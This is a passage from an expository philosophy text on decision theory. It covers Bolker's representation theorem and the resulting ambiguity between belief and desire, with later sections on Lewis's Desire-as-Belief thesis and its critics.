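The act that would be the most welcome news is not always the best one to choose. Broome describes a game between twins who think very much alike. If both act nice, each gets 5, and if both act nasty, each gets 1. If only one acts nasty, she gets 7 and her sister gets nothing. If one twin is 90 per cent sure that her sister will act as she does, acting nice has a desirability of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, and acting nasty 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. But her choice doesn't influence her sister's, and whatever her sister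 does, she gets more by acting nasty. Broome grants that this may be a serious weakness in a theory of decision. He defends Jeffrey's theory as a theory of valuation, since the twin would have good reason to be pleased if she learned that she was going to act nice.

### Bolker's theorem

Bolker assumed that an agent's preferences form a total preorder over all propositions except the impossible one, and that they are continuous in a technical sense. He added two conditions, averaging and impartiality.

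Averaging requires "A or B" to lie between A and B in the ranking whenever A and B cannot both be true. Someone who prefers winning first prize to winning second prize should rank "I have won first or second prize" in between. If she is indifferent between A and B, she must also be indifferent between "A or B" and each of them.

Impartiality concerns a test of whether two propositions are equally probable. Suppose A and B are both worth 0 to the agent, C is worth 10 and has a probability of 0.2, and no two of the three can be true together. If A has a probability of 0.3, "A or C" is worth 0.2 × 10 / 0.5 = 4. If B has a probability of 0.1, "B or C" is worth 0.2 × 10 / 0.3, or about 6.7. Adding B to C lowers the value less because B is less probable than A. So the agent is indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C" only if A and B are equally probable. Impartiality requires this test to give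 the same answer for every C that is better or worse than A and B.

Broome is uneasy about the impartiality axiom because it can only be explained using the formula that Bolker wanted to derive, and he says Savage's P4 has the same fault. In *The Logic of Decision*, a talk in Jeffrey's honour, Bolker (1998) compared impartiality to Euclid's parallel postulate and called it a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles". If he is right, Jeffrey's theory relies on gambles more than it appears to.

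Bolker proved that for any preferences that meet these conditions, there is a probability function P and a second function Q such that the agent prefers A to B exactly when Q(A)/P(A) is greater than Q(B)/P(B). This ratio is the desirability V(A), so Q(A) is A's probability times its desirability. If A and B cannot both be true, Q(A or B) = Q(A) + Q(B), as with P, but Q can be negative. P is above zero for every proposition in the ranking, because adding a proposition with zero probability to A would leave A's desirability unchanged, which would violate averaging.

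Samet and Schmeidler (2019) later proved a related theorem, using some axioms like Savage's and some like Bolker's. Their agent also ranks events by desirability, and they derive the outcomes she cares about from this ranking instead of assuming them.

### A confident student and an uncertain one

Bolker also worked out exactly how much P and V can vary. If they represent an agent's preferences, then so do

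P'(A) = P(A) × (cV(A) + d)

V'(A) = (aV(A) + b) / (cV(A) + d)

for any numbers a, b, c and d that meet three conditions:

- ad − bc > 0, which stops the ranking from reversing.
- cV(A) + d > 0 for every proposition A, which keeps all the probabilities positive.
- cV(T) + d = 1, where T is the proposition that is true in every world. This makes the probabilities add up to 1.

No other probabilities and desirabilities represent the same preferences. The ranking survives because

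V'(A) − V'(B) = (ad − bc)(V(A) − V(B)) / [(cV(A) + d)(cV(B) + d)]

and everything on the right apart from V(A) − V(B) is positive. If c is 0, then d is 1, and only the zero and the unit of desirability can change, just as in Savage's theory. Any other value of c changes the probabilities too.

Suppose a student is waiting for an exam result. She gives passing and failing a probability of 0.5 each, and their desirabilities are 1 and −1. With a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1, passing has a new probability of 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 and a new desirability of 1 / 1.5 = 2/3. Failing has a new probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and a new desirability of −1 / 0.5 = −2.

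We need more propositions to show that the ranking stays the same. Suppose that, whatever the result, the letter is equally likely to come on Monday or Tuesday, and she doesn't care which.

| Proposition | P | V | P' | V' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She passes | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 2/3 |
| She passes, or she fails and hears on Monday | 0.75 | 1/3 | 0.875 | 2/7 |
| She passes or fails | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
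| She fails, or she passes and hears on Monday | 0.75 | −1/3 | 0.625 | −2/5 |
| She fails | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |

Both V and V' fall from each row to the next, so both descriptions rank the propositions in the same order. But with P and V, the student thinks she is as likely to pass as to fail, while with P' and V', she thinks she is three times as likely to pass, and failing would be three times as bad as passing would be good. We cannot tell from her preferences which description is right. In this example c can be any number between −1 and 1, so her preferences are compatible with any probability of passing between 0 and 1.

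A gamble would distinguish the two descriptions. Suppose the examiners offered to replace her result with the toss of a fair coin. The uncertain student would be indifferent, because a toss between 1 and −1 is worth 0, the same as her present situation. The confident student would refuse, because to her the toss is worth (2/3 − 2) / 2, or −2/3. But coins don't decide exam results, and Jeffrey's theory doesn't require her to rank such a gamble. According to Broome, who credits the explanation to Bolker and Jeffrey, other theories determine probabilities more tightly because they start from a richer set of preferences, many of them about things that could not happen.

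Bolker's transformation still allows much less freedom than state-dependent utility, which makes almost any probabilities compatible with the same preferences. Apart from the zero and unit of desirability, only c can vary. If two propositions are equally desirable, the transformation multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same. If a proposition is as desirable as T, its probability doesn't change. The student's probability of hearing on Monday, for example, is 0.5 in both descriptions. Her preferences therefore determine some of her beliefs, but not how likely she considers something she wants compared with something she dreads.

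### Turning the axes

Vladimir Nesov presented a similar result geometrically in *Bayesian Utility* (2009). Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski later developed the picture and described the change from one pair of functions to another as a rotation.

We can draw each proposition as an arrow from the origin of a graph. Its horizontal length is the proposition's probability, and its height is Q, the probability times the desirability, so its slope is the desirability. For the uncertain student, passing is the arrow (0.5, 0.5), with a slope of 1, and failing is the arrow (0.5, −0.5), with a slope of −1. When A and B can't both be true, placing their arrows end to end gives the arrow for "A or B". "She passes or fails" is therefore (1, 0), with a slope of 0.

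The agent prefers whichever arrow points more steeply upwards. Her preferences determine the order of the arrows but not the position of the axes. We can therefore stretch, slant or turn the whole picture without changing the order, as long as no arrow passes the vertical. The student's case is a slant that keeps every arrow's height the same and moves the arrow for passing to (0.75, 0.5) and the arrow for failing to (0.25, −0.5).

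In Demski's example of a rotation, a traveller can take a left or a right path and doesn't know which of two worlds she is in. In the left world, the left path leads to a rich and generous city, and the right path leads to bandits. In the right world, the right path leads to a fairly nice village, and the left path leads to a swamp. She gives all four combinations of world and path the same probability. The table shows what happens if we turn every arrow 30 degrees anticlockwise and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.

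| | Probability before | Desirability before | Probability after | Desirability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path, left world | 0.25 | 1 | 0.11 | 3.73 |
| Right path, left world | 0.25 | −1 | 0.39 | −0.27 |
| Left path, right world | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Right path, right world | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.51 |

Before the rotation, going left is worth 0.25 and going right is worth −0.25. Afterwards they are worth 0.97 and 0.29, so she still goes left. But her choice of path is now evidence about which world she is in. Before the rotation, she considers the two worlds equally likely whichever path she takes. Afterwards, if she goes left, the probability that she is in the right world is about 0.75.

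### Is the rotation only a trick?

One reader of Nesov's account objected online that applying any increasing function to the numbers behind a ranking trivially preserves the ranking, and asked why Nesov's function mattered. It matters because most increasing functions don't produce expected utilities. For example, cubing all the desirabilities would preserve their order, but by Bolker's theorem no probabilities would make the cubed numbers obey Jeffrey's formula.

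Nesov also showed that preferences constrain probabilities. If A, B and C are incompatible and equally probable, an agent who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer "A or C" to "B or C". If she instead prefers "B or C" to "A or C", no choice of utilities is consistent with equal probabilities, so an observer could infer that her probabilities are unequal. For example, her preferences would fit probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 and utilities of 10, 8 and 0 for A, B and C. "A or C" is then worth 1 / 0.4 = 2.5, and "B or C" is worth 4.8 / 0.9, or about 5.3.

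One reader questioned where the traveller got probabilities for her own actions, and how her choice of path could be correlated with a hidden fact that it didn't influence. Demski replied that these probabilities don't affect the decision, and that the correlation is strange but follows from the axioms.

The conclusion does follow, but the complaint has some merit. If the traveller is sure that the world doesn't depend on her path, the rotated probabilities misdescribe her beliefs, but her ranking of propositions doesn't show that she is sure of this. The rotation also preserves her ranking only under Jeffrey's rule, which counts her acts as evidence. A causal decision theorist would weight each world by its unconditional probability, and so would sometimes choose differently after a rotation.

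The picture alone does not usually restore the difference between probability and utility, although another reader suggested that it does. Because probabilities are positive, every arrow lies on the same side of the vertical axis. If no other line through the origin had all the arrows on one side, we could pick out the vertical axis, and probability would be the direction at right angles to it. But there are usually many such lines, and each gives different probabilities.

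### Desires without limits

The steepest arrows determine how many such lines there are. The traveller's steepest upward arrow is at 45 degrees, so we can turn her picture anticlockwise by any angle smaller than that. If an agent's desirabilities had neither an upper nor a lower limit, some of her arrows would point almost straight up and others almost straight down, so we couldn't turn her picture at all. In Broome's algebra, cV(A) + d could then be positive for every proposition only if c were 0, so the probabilities would be unique.

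Desirabilities that are unlimited in only one direction are not enough to make the split between belief and desire unique. Suppose an agent's desirabilities range upwards from −1 without limit, and the tautology T has desirability 0. Dividing each desirability V by 0.5V + 1 brings them all below 2, and Bolker's conditions allow this. The lack of an upper limit may therefore only reflect the choice of scale.

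Most other decision theories exclude unlimited utilities because they would allow gambles like the St Petersburg game, where the possible prizes grow as fast as their probabilities shrink, making the expected utility infinite. Jeffrey's agent doesn't have to rank gambles with invented probabilities, so the problem doesn't arise for her.

Still, this is an odd basis for unique beliefs. Broome complains that neither Bolker nor Jeffrey gives an intuitive account of what distinguishes preferences with no limit in either direction. Agents with such preferences have no best or worst proposition, but this doesn't distinguish them, because some agents with limited desires have none either. It would also be strange if a person had a definite opinion about her exam only when there was no limit to how good or bad she thought things could be.

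### Belief as a second starting point

James Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, starts with an agent who ranks propositions by how much she wants them to be true and, separately, by how likely she thinks they are. The likelihood ranking has its own axioms, and an axiom called coherence connects it to her preferences.

The student's letter illustrates coherence. Passing is as good on Monday as on Tuesday, and failing is equally bad on both days. Suppose she considers failing on Monday as likely as failing on Tuesday. Coherence then requires her to prefer hearing on Monday to hearing on Tuesday if and only if she considers passing on Monday more likely than passing on Tuesday.

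Joyce proves that an agent who satisfies his axioms has a unique probability function and desirabilities that are unique up to the choice of zero and unit. In the exam example, one extra fact about the student's beliefs is enough to get this uniqueness. Only c was undetermined, and it must be 0 if the student considers passing exactly as likely as failing.

Joyce's theorem also covers beliefs and preferences under a supposition, so both causal and evidential decision theorists can use it. They can use it to compare acts that an agent is certain she won't perform, which Jeffrey's formula can't do because it would have to divide by a probability of zero.

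Joyce considers it "wrong-headed" to reduce the laws of rational belief to the laws of rational desire. He thinks the reduction leads to an unacceptable pragmatism about belief and forces theorists to assume too much about the structure of preferences. But his alternative gives up Ramsey and Savage's original ambition of deriving an agent's beliefs from preferences alone. It turns the agent's comparisons of likelihood into numbers, and an observer still has to find out what those comparisons are.

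Richard Bradley looked for a solution in conditional attitudes. In his doctoral dissertation, *The Representation of Beliefs and Desires Within Decision Theory* (1997), he interprets the lack of unique probabilities in Jeffrey's theory as a formal statement of the general problem that a person's behaviour doesn't settle what she believes and desires. He first defines how desirable one thing is given another, then studies attitudes to conditional information. An agent's attitudes to claims such as "if it rains, I will get wet" can supply evidence about her beliefs that is missing from her ranking of simpler propositions.

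### Probability as caring

Nesov drew the more radical conclusion that, since P and Q are both just devices for representing preferences, "there is nothing inherently 'epistemic' about P". One way to develop this idea is to treat the probability of a world as a measure of how much the agent cares about what happens there. On this view, the student who gives passing a probability of 0.75 cares more about the worlds where she passes, and less about the worlds where she fails, than the student who gives it 0.5. Her higher probability isn't a more hopeful forecast, and she compensates for it by valuing the results differently.

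The physicist E. T. Jaynes derived the rules of probability from requirements of consistent reasoning, and brought in utility only later, when he turned to decisions. He held that two people with the same information should assign the same probabilities, even if they want different things. If the student knows that half of all candidates pass, and knows nothing else that bears on her result, she should assign a probability of 0.5 to passing, however much she dreads failing.

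Watching how her preferences change as she learns doesn't settle the matter, because the standard rule for learning preserves the ambiguity. Her preference between A and B after learning E is the same as her earlier preference between "A and E" and "B and E", and the two descriptions already agreed about that. Nesov makes the related point that the agent can update Q by exactly the same rule as P.

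If an agent already has a complete set of preferences, her actions don't depend on how an observer splits those preferences into belief and desire, and it is easy to see probability as one more aspect of what she wants. But most people don't have a complete set. A student deciding whether to pay for a resit course in advance has to estimate her chance of failing before she can know which option she prefers. The pass rate is a reason for her to adopt a probability of 0.5, and nothing in her evidence supports 0.75. The caring view has trouble explaining this difference, because it gives no reason why facts about other candidates should determine how much she cares about each world.

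### Different beliefs or different units?

Perhaps the two students differ only in notation, as 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit do. Lyle Zynda showed in 2000 that degrees of belief allow such changes of notation, with an example that Elliott discusses in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*. Zynda replaces every probability p with b = 9p + 1, so that 0.5 becomes 5.5 and certainty becomes 10. These numbers don't obey the rules of probability, and an agent who used them in the ordinary formula for expected utility would get the wrong answers. But if she also changes the formula, adding up bu − u instead of pu, where u is utility, each term is 9pu and she ranks her acts exactly as before.

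The philosopher Alan Hájek replied in 2008 that numbers such as 5.5 are not probabilities, because they violate the axioms that define probability. Elliott considers this beside the point, because numbers only represent beliefs, and we can represent the same belief on more than one scale. Length is similar. On our usual scale, placing two rods end to end adds their lengths. We could use a scale on which it multiplies their lengths instead, and the rods would be the same, though we would have to rewrite the laws of physics to match.

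Elliott calls his position structural realism. On this view, beliefs are real psychological states that help to cause preferences, and two sets of numbers represent the same beliefs if one is a re-expression of the other. A re-expression has to replace equal numbers with equal numbers and keep belief and desire independent, so that any beliefs in the theory can go with any desires.

Bolker's transformation fails this test. Zynda's formula turns every 0.5 into 5.5, but Bolker's turns the student's 0.5 for passing into 0.75 and her 0.5 for failing into 0.25. No change in the scale for belief could produce this difference, which comes from how much she wants each result. Elliott also denies that state-dependent descriptions are mere re-expressions. A structural realist should therefore conclude that the uncertain student and the confident student have different beliefs, even though they have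 the same preferences between propositions. Constructivists, who regard probabilities as only a way to describe patterns in preferences, would say that these are two descriptions of the same student.

### Are beliefs whatever best explains choices?

Interpretivists hold that a person's beliefs and desires are just the probabilities and utilities that make sense of her choices. Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg call a version of this view "characterisational representationalism", and they reject it. Bolker's theorem is a problem for interpretivists. If several sets of probabilities fit the student's preferences equally well, they must either say that she has no definite opinion about her chances or find some further fact to choose between the sets. In the exam example, having no definite opinion would mean that every probability strictly between 0 and 1 fits her equally well, so if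 she told us she thinks her chances are even, she would not be reporting a belief she actually has. Interpretivists also have as much trouble as Savage with a person who is indifferent between all outcomes, whom Lina Eriksson and Hájek imagine as a Zen monk.

Elliott adds that choices don't even reveal preferences. Suppose someone has 100 options, and an observer wants to know how she ranks the 83rd and the 84th. The usual method is to ask which she would choose if they were the only two. But she would first have to learn that the other options had become impossible, which would change many of her other beliefs about how the world works. Her choice would then be poor evidence of what she prefers now. And many propositions in Jeffrey's theory, such as "it rains", aren't things anyone can choose.

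Elliott also presents David Lewis's argument for a further ambiguity. Suppose three worlds differ in ways that could never show up in the agent's behaviour or sensory evidence. In one description, their probabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and their values are 3, 6 and 9. In another, the probabilities are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the values are 9, 6 and 3. The average value of the three worlds, weighted by probability, is 7 in both cases, so the agent makes the same choices. The best world is also the most probable in both descriptions, but it is a different world in each. Bolker's transformation cannot turn one description into the other, so this ambiguity is in addition to the one his transformation produces.

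Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* defends Lewis's own solution. For Lewis, the basic unit is a person's whole system of beliefs and desires, which has typical causes in her experience and typical effects on her behaviour. We assign probabilities and utilities to the system to keep track of this causal role, much as we assign numbers to temperatures. When several assignments fit equally well, we should choose one on which her attitudes would be reasonable for someone who had lived her life. The uncertain student has seen that half of all candidates pass, so 0.5 is the better interpretation.

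This still allows for an overconfident student. Lewis looked at what a type of physical state typically does across many people, and did not require it to do the same in every person. A student may therefore be in a state that usually results from a record of good marks, and so count as confident, even if her own marks have been poor.

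## Can desiring something be the same as believing it good?

The theories of Savage, Jeffrey and Joyce all use one function to represent an agent's beliefs and another to represent its desires. Some philosophers suspect the desire function is unnecessary, because wanting something may just be believing it would be good. In 1988 David Lewis expressed this idea in Jeffrey's framework and argued that no rational agent who learns from evidence could conform to it. Critics have challenged almost every step of his argument.

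### A vote for Meane

Lewis imagines your philosophy department choosing between two candidates, Meane and Neiss. Neiss is an affable old friend of yours. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe doing so would be good, all things considered. An anti-Humean concludes that a belief has moved you to act against your desires. Lewis replies that some desires are warm and others cold, and that you had a cold desire to hire the best candidate.

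An anti-Humean can accept this reply and still deny that the cold desire is anything over and above the belief. Lewis formalised that position as the Desire-as-Belief thesis. For every proposition A there is another proposition, written A° and pronounced "A halo", which we can read as "A is good". For every rational agent,

V(A) = P(A°)

where V is desirability and P is probability. If you are 80 per cent sure that it would be good for Meane to get the job, its desirability for you is 0.8. The thesis therefore needs a scale on which desirability runs from 0 to 1. It also treats goodness as all or nothing, so that only belief comes in degrees.

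*Supposition and Choice* (Collins 1996) shows that desiring A to degree x cannot be the same as being certain that A is good to degree x. Suppose you think it equally likely that hiring Meane would be good to degree 0.9 and to degree 0.1. Your desire should be the average, 0.5. If desire were the same as certainty about goodness, you would have to be certain that hiring Meane is good to degree 0.5, which you are certain is false. On that view, nobody could be rational and unsure how good something is.

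Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, read Lewis's thesis as a requirement of rationality. As a claim about human psychology, it would need no mathematical refutation, since people often want things they believe to be bad. Some Humeans can also accept the thesis if it is a requirement of rationality. Michael Smith, a prominent defender of the Humean theory, allows that rationality may require certain beliefs and desires to occur together. "Good" could even mean "satisfies my considered desires", which would suit someone who thinks values are subjective. So a proof that the thesis is false would be awkward for many people besides Lewis's opponents.

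### Lewis's proof

Lewis gave a simpler proof in a second paper in 1996. Write V_A for the agent's desirabilities after she learns that A is true.

1. V(A) = P(A°). This is the thesis.
2. V_A(A) = V(A). Learning that A is true does not change how desirable A is. This premise is known as Invariance.
3. V_A(A) = P(A° | A). The thesis must still hold after she learns A, and her new probability for A° is then her old probability conditional on A.
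4. Therefore P(A° | A) = P(A°), which means that A° is independent of A.
5. The thesis applies to every rational state of mind, so A° must remain independent of A whatever she learns next.
6. Some evidence destroys the independence, so the thesis is false.

Invariance seems to follow from Jeffrey's formula. The formula's weights are already conditional on A, so learning A doesn't change them. If the values of the worlds also stay the same, so does the desirability of A.

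For the last step, suppose a member of the department is on leave during the vote. She gives a probability of 0.5 to the proposition that Meane gets the job (A) and 0.5 to the proposition that it would be good if Meane got it (A°), and she considers the two independent. A reliable colleague then tells her only that at least one of them is true.

| | Before the message | After the message |
|---|---|---|
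| Meane gets the job, and this is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane gets the job, and this is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Neiss gets the job, but Meane would have been good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Neiss gets the job, and Meane would not have been good | 1/4 | 0 |
| Probability of A° | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Probability of A° given A | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The message rules out only a world in which Neiss gets the job. The desirability of A depends entirely on worlds in which Meane gets it, so it stays at 1/2. But the probability of A° depends on all the worlds, so she is now more confident that Meane would have been good, and her belief no longer matches her desire.

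Lewis's original proof covers evidence that the agent doesn't fully trust. If the message only raises her probability for "A or A°" from 0.75 to 0.9, the probability of A° rises to 0.6 and the desirability of A stays at 0.5. Requiring only that desire and belief be close, or proportional, wouldn't help either. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, observe that the two can differ greatly and that either can be higher.

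The argument is compatible with desire and belief sometimes matching, as they did before the message. Williams (2010) remarks in *Counterfactual desire as belief* that someone who regards the match merely as an ideal of harmony between motive and judgement would have to worry that it is fragile, since a single piece of information can end it.

### Opinionation or indifference

In *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference*, Horacio Arló-Costa, John Collins and Isaac Levi gave a simpler proof than Lewis's first one. They showed that the desire-as-belief thesis can hold only for an agent who has no real uncertainty or no real preferences.

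The thesis fails even when the agent is uncertain among only three worlds. Let world 1 be worth 1 and world 2 be worth 0, and let world 3 have any value. A is true in worlds 1 and 2 only. If the agent learns that world 2 is not actual, A can be true only in world 1, so its desirability is 1. By the thesis, she must then be certain of A°, so A° must be true in world 3. If she instead learns that world 1 is not actual, the desirability of A is 0. She must then be certain that A° is false, so A° must be false in world 3. But A° cannot be both true and false in the same world.

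In *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, Byrne and Hájek (1997) strengthened Lewis's second result and examined whether it holds under rival decision theories and other rules for changing one's mind. They also suggested three responses for the anti-Humean, who can adopt a causal decision theory, say that the refutation applies only to hyper-idealised agents, or deny that decision theory can express her view.

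Pointing to the idealisation may not help. Hájek and Pettit note that a person plausibly has only finitely many degrees of belief. Some degrees of desire might then match none of them, so the thesis would fail before the agent learned anything. Another response is to deny that decision theory can express anti-Humeanism. Williams thinks this would be bad news for everybody, because anti-Humeans could no longer use its mathematics to work out what their view implies.

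### Facts and values on separate axes

Williams doubts that every proposition could be an agent's total evidence. The colleague's message is a strange thing to learn because it mixes a fact about the vote with a judgement about its merits.

Bradley and List built a model in which no one receives such messages. Each world combines a factual state, such as Meane getting the job, with an evaluative state, such as its being good for Meane to get it. The probability of a world is the probability of its factual state times that of its evaluative state. The absent member's original probabilities fit this pattern, since each of her four worlds has probability 1/2 × 1/2. If she learns only that Meane got the job, her probability for A° stays at 1/2. As long as she learns only purely factual propositions, she can satisfy both Invariance and a version of the thesis restricted to factual propositions.

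The drawback is that what happens can never be evidence of what is good. If the absent member trusts her colleagues to hire well, learning that they chose Meane should make her more confident that Meane was a good choice, but the model rules this out. Bradley and List answer that in such cases we should give up Invariance instead. They say it is no surprise that we evaluate A differently after learning that it is true if A is correlated with A°.

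But Jeffrey's formula allows for this correlation, so the desirability of Meane's getting the job already reflects the department's good judgement before she hears the news. To break Invariance, the news would have to change the value of at least one complete world. Bradley and List use the example of a decathlon to try to show that news can do this. An athlete who is good at the high jump and poor at the 100 metres will prefer worlds in which the standard of athleticism favours high-jumpers. If she learns that she will do well in the 100 metres, she may instead prefer worlds in which it favours sprinters. A defender of Lewis can reply that the athlete is comparing standards while unsure how she will perform. A complete world settles both the standard and her performance, and nothing in the example changes the value of such a world.

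Their restriction also excludes much of what an anti-Humean wanted. The version they find least objectionable applies only to complete descriptions of the facts, so it does not apply to "Meane gets the job", which is far from complete.

### What would happen if A were true

Causal decision theorists measure the value of an act A differently from Jeffrey. On one causal theory, the agent takes each world where A is false and moves its probability to the world that would have resulted if A had been true. This method is called imaging. Collins explains the difference with an analogy from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in which probability is mud spread over a table. Jeffrey's method wipes away the mud outside the region A, while imaging slides it to the nearest point inside.

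Collins proves that the Desire-as-Belief thesis holds on this theory if goodness is all or nothing and every world has a single nearest world in which A is true. A° is then the proposition that things would be good if A were true. After the colleague's message, the absent member gives three worlds a probability of 1/3 each. In one of them Neiss gets the job but Meane would have been good, so imaging moves its probability to the world in which Meane gets the job and this is good. The causal value of A is now 2/3, the same as the probability of A°. If she then learns that Meane did get the job, both fall to 1/2, so desire still matches belief but Invariance fails.

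Lewis was a causal decision theorist about choice, but he didn't think causal decision theory described desire. Suppose an action would serve your ends but would also be evidence that you are predestined to a dreadful misfortune. Lewis says you should perform it, since you can't change your destiny, but that you don't desire to, because you want good news. Collins doubts that our ordinary concept of desire is so clearly tied to good news rather than to choice. People disagree sharply about such cases, and he suspects that the concept is indeterminate. If so, Lewis's proof concerns only one of the things we might mean by desire.

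Williams's more damaging objection is that imaging is only one way to formulate causal decision theory, and Lewis's argument works again against other versions. These use the objective chance of each outcome given the act, or the agent's hypotheses about what depends on what. If the absent member knows that the chances of her four possibilities are 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0, the chance of a good result given that Meane gets the job is 1/2, and the chance of A° is 2/3.

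The thesis therefore survives only with imaging, which Williams considers a bad guide to action. He imagines a game in which the devil tosses a fair coin many times. You go to hell if every toss lands heads, and get two sweets otherwise. If you refuse to play, you get one sweet. On the theories of counterfactuals that Lewis and Williams defend, if you don't play, it can be simply true that the coin would not have landed heads every time. Imaging then gives hell no weight, so playing comes out better. A theory based on chance gives hell a tiny weight, which is enough to make refusing better. The example relies on particular theories of counterfactuals, but Williams expects similar problems wherever the weights from imaging differ from the chances.

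### Goodness that moves with the agent

Lewis's proof and the three-world case both keep A° fixed while the agent's probabilities change. Hájek and Pettit propose letting A° vary. They require only that each state of mind have some proposition whose probability matches the desirability of A, not that the same proposition match in every state. When the colleague's message would otherwise separate belief from desire, "A is good" can come to express a different proposition whose probability matches the desirability of A.

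Lewis had considered this move and called it "too easy", because a proposition with the right probability will nearly always exist, and we have no grounds to say that it means "A is good". Hájek and Pettit answer that several ethical theories let the content of "good" or "right" vary for independent reasons. According to one form of subjectivism, someone who calls a thing good reports that she approves of it, so the same sentence expresses a different proposition for each speaker. Many consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best expected results by the agent's own probabilities, so what makes "this is right" true can change whenever her probabilities do.

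A familiar objection to such theories is that they seem to leave no room for disagreement. If one person says that hiring Meane is good and another denies it, each is describing her own attitudes, and both can be correct. Hájek and Pettit reply that people may assume their minds work alike. A difference in attitude would then be a sign that someone has made a mistake or lacks information, so they would still have something to argue about.

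They do not defend any of these theories, but claim only that Lewis's proof does not refute them. They also grant that their way around the proof may not conflict with the spirit of Hume's view, since he was surely concerned with beliefs about a world independent of our desires. The belief that I approve of hiring Meane is about my own attitudes, and few Humeans would be disturbed to learn that a rational person's desires match it.

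### Is it still desirable once you have it?

Stefánsson rejects Invariance itself, first in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* and then with Bradley. In Jeffrey's theory, a tautology T such as "A or not A" has the desirability

V(T) = P(A)V(A) + P(not A)V(not A)

Jeffrey conventionally set this at 0, since the truth of a tautology is no news. As the agent becomes more confident of A, the second term shrinks towards nothing, so V(A) must approach 0. Suppose that surviving the day would be better than dying by 1,000 units:

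| Probability of surviving | Desirability of surviving | Desirability of dying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | −500 |
| 0.999 | 1 | −999 |
| 1 | 0 | undefined |

Someone already certain that she will survive does not welcome the news that she will. Bradley and Stefánsson find the same idea in Plato's *Symposium*, where Socrates says that we desire only what we do not already have. Economists who measure desire by willingness to pay have a similar reason to reject Invariance, because nobody pays to bring about what has already happened.

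Lewis argued for Invariance on the grounds that a complete world includes the truth about what is good, so we can evaluate it without consulting our own opinions. On this view, if pain were the sole good and we were all about to suffer excruciating pain for ever, that would be good, even though pain is not in fact good. Bradley and Stefánsson object that a world complete in this sense would have to include a claim about its own goodness. An anti-Humean can believe that rain tomorrow would be good without accepting that such self-referential propositions exist.

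Their objection to Invariance depends heavily on where the zero is. In the table, surviving is 1,000 units better than dying in both rows where they can be compared, and only the zero point has moved. On the original scale, surviving would still be worth 500 after it became certain, and the tautology would also have risen to 500. Stefánsson reports that Jeffrey and Joyce both assume Invariance. Jeffrey also considered letting the tautology's value change, though Bradley and Stefánsson think he was right to keep it constant.

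If the tautology's desirability stays constant, the Desire-as-Belief thesis implies that an agent who learns A must give A°, the proposition that A is good, a probability equal to that constant, whatever A is. This is because learning A makes its desirability equal to the tautology's. A woman who learns that her friend has drowned must be exactly as confident that this is good as she would have been about his rescue, had she learned of that instead. This is absurd if "good" has its usual meaning. It makes sense only if "good" means something like "better than I now expect", in which case its content shifts with her beliefs, much as Hájek and Pettit proposed.

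Bradley and Stefánsson reply that the ranking of worlds can stay fixed while their numerical values change, and that an objectivist about value should care about the ranking. Some objectivists will still resist the idea that how good a thing is depends on how likely it is. According to Bradley and Stefánsson, the work of Ruth Weintraub and Steven Daskal points indirectly to the need for other responses. One is to let the tautology's desirability vary, but if the values of worlds then stay fixed, Invariance holds again and Lewis's proof goes through. The other is to detach the thesis from Jeffrey's theory. Williams notes that Weintraub mentions this possibility, but it requires another account of desire that does better than imaging.

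### Ann and Bob

Bradley and Stefánsson also argue against the thesis without using Invariance. You are sailing with two friends, Ann and Bob, who fall overboard and are about to drown. You are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, and equally certain that saving Bob would be. You find saving both about twice as desirable as saving one.

If you are 90 per cent sure that saving Ann would be good, the thesis implies that saving her has a desirability of 0.9. Saving both friends should be about twice as desirable, but no probability can reach 1.8. If you are 95 per cent sure that saving both would be good, the thesis implies that saving both is less than 6 per cent more desirable than saving Ann alone. For saving both to be twice as desirable, you could be at most 50 per cent sure that saving Ann would be good. With six friends in the water, saving all of them could be six times as desirable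 as saving one only if your probability that saving that one would be good were at most one in six.

The thesis sets the zero of desirability at what is certainly not good, which answers the objection that "twice as desirable" has no meaning because the zero is arbitrary. If letting both drown has that value, saving both is twice as desirable as saving only Ann when you are indifferent between saving only Ann for certain and an even chance of saving both or neither. That indifference does not seem irrational.

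The example refutes every version of the thesis on which goodness is all or nothing, including the causal version and the one in which A° varies with the agent. Lewis used two levels of goodness for simplicity, and Collins thought adding more would gain nothing. Collins was right about Lewis's proof, which Lewis extended to many levels, but the two-level thesis has a problem of its own.

### Desire as expected goodness

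Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, argued that Humeans and anti-Humeans alike should accept a different thesis, that a rational person desires something to the extent of its expected goodness. Suppose every world is good to some degree g. Then

V(A) = Σ g × P(the world is good to degree g | A)

This accounts for the case of Ann and Bob. If worlds in which you save one friend are good to degree 1 and worlds in which you save both are good to degree 2, you can be certain of both facts and desire saving both twice as much as saving one. The formula is also consistent with decision theory. Bradley and Stefánsson derive it from Jeffrey's own formula by grouping worlds of equal value.

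For the same reason, it settles little between Humeans and anti-Humeans. Broome says they disagree about whether people's desires ultimately determine what makes a world good, which Humeans accept and anti-Humeans deny. An anti-Humean can still say that beliefs about how good complete worlds are fix all our desires. Williams points out that it is natural to want more, such as an explanation of how believing it is good to give this money to charity could move someone to give it.

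To provide that, one might look for a proposition, "A is good", whose probability always equals the expected goodness of A. With two levels of goodness, this means finding an A° such that

P(A°) = P(G | A)

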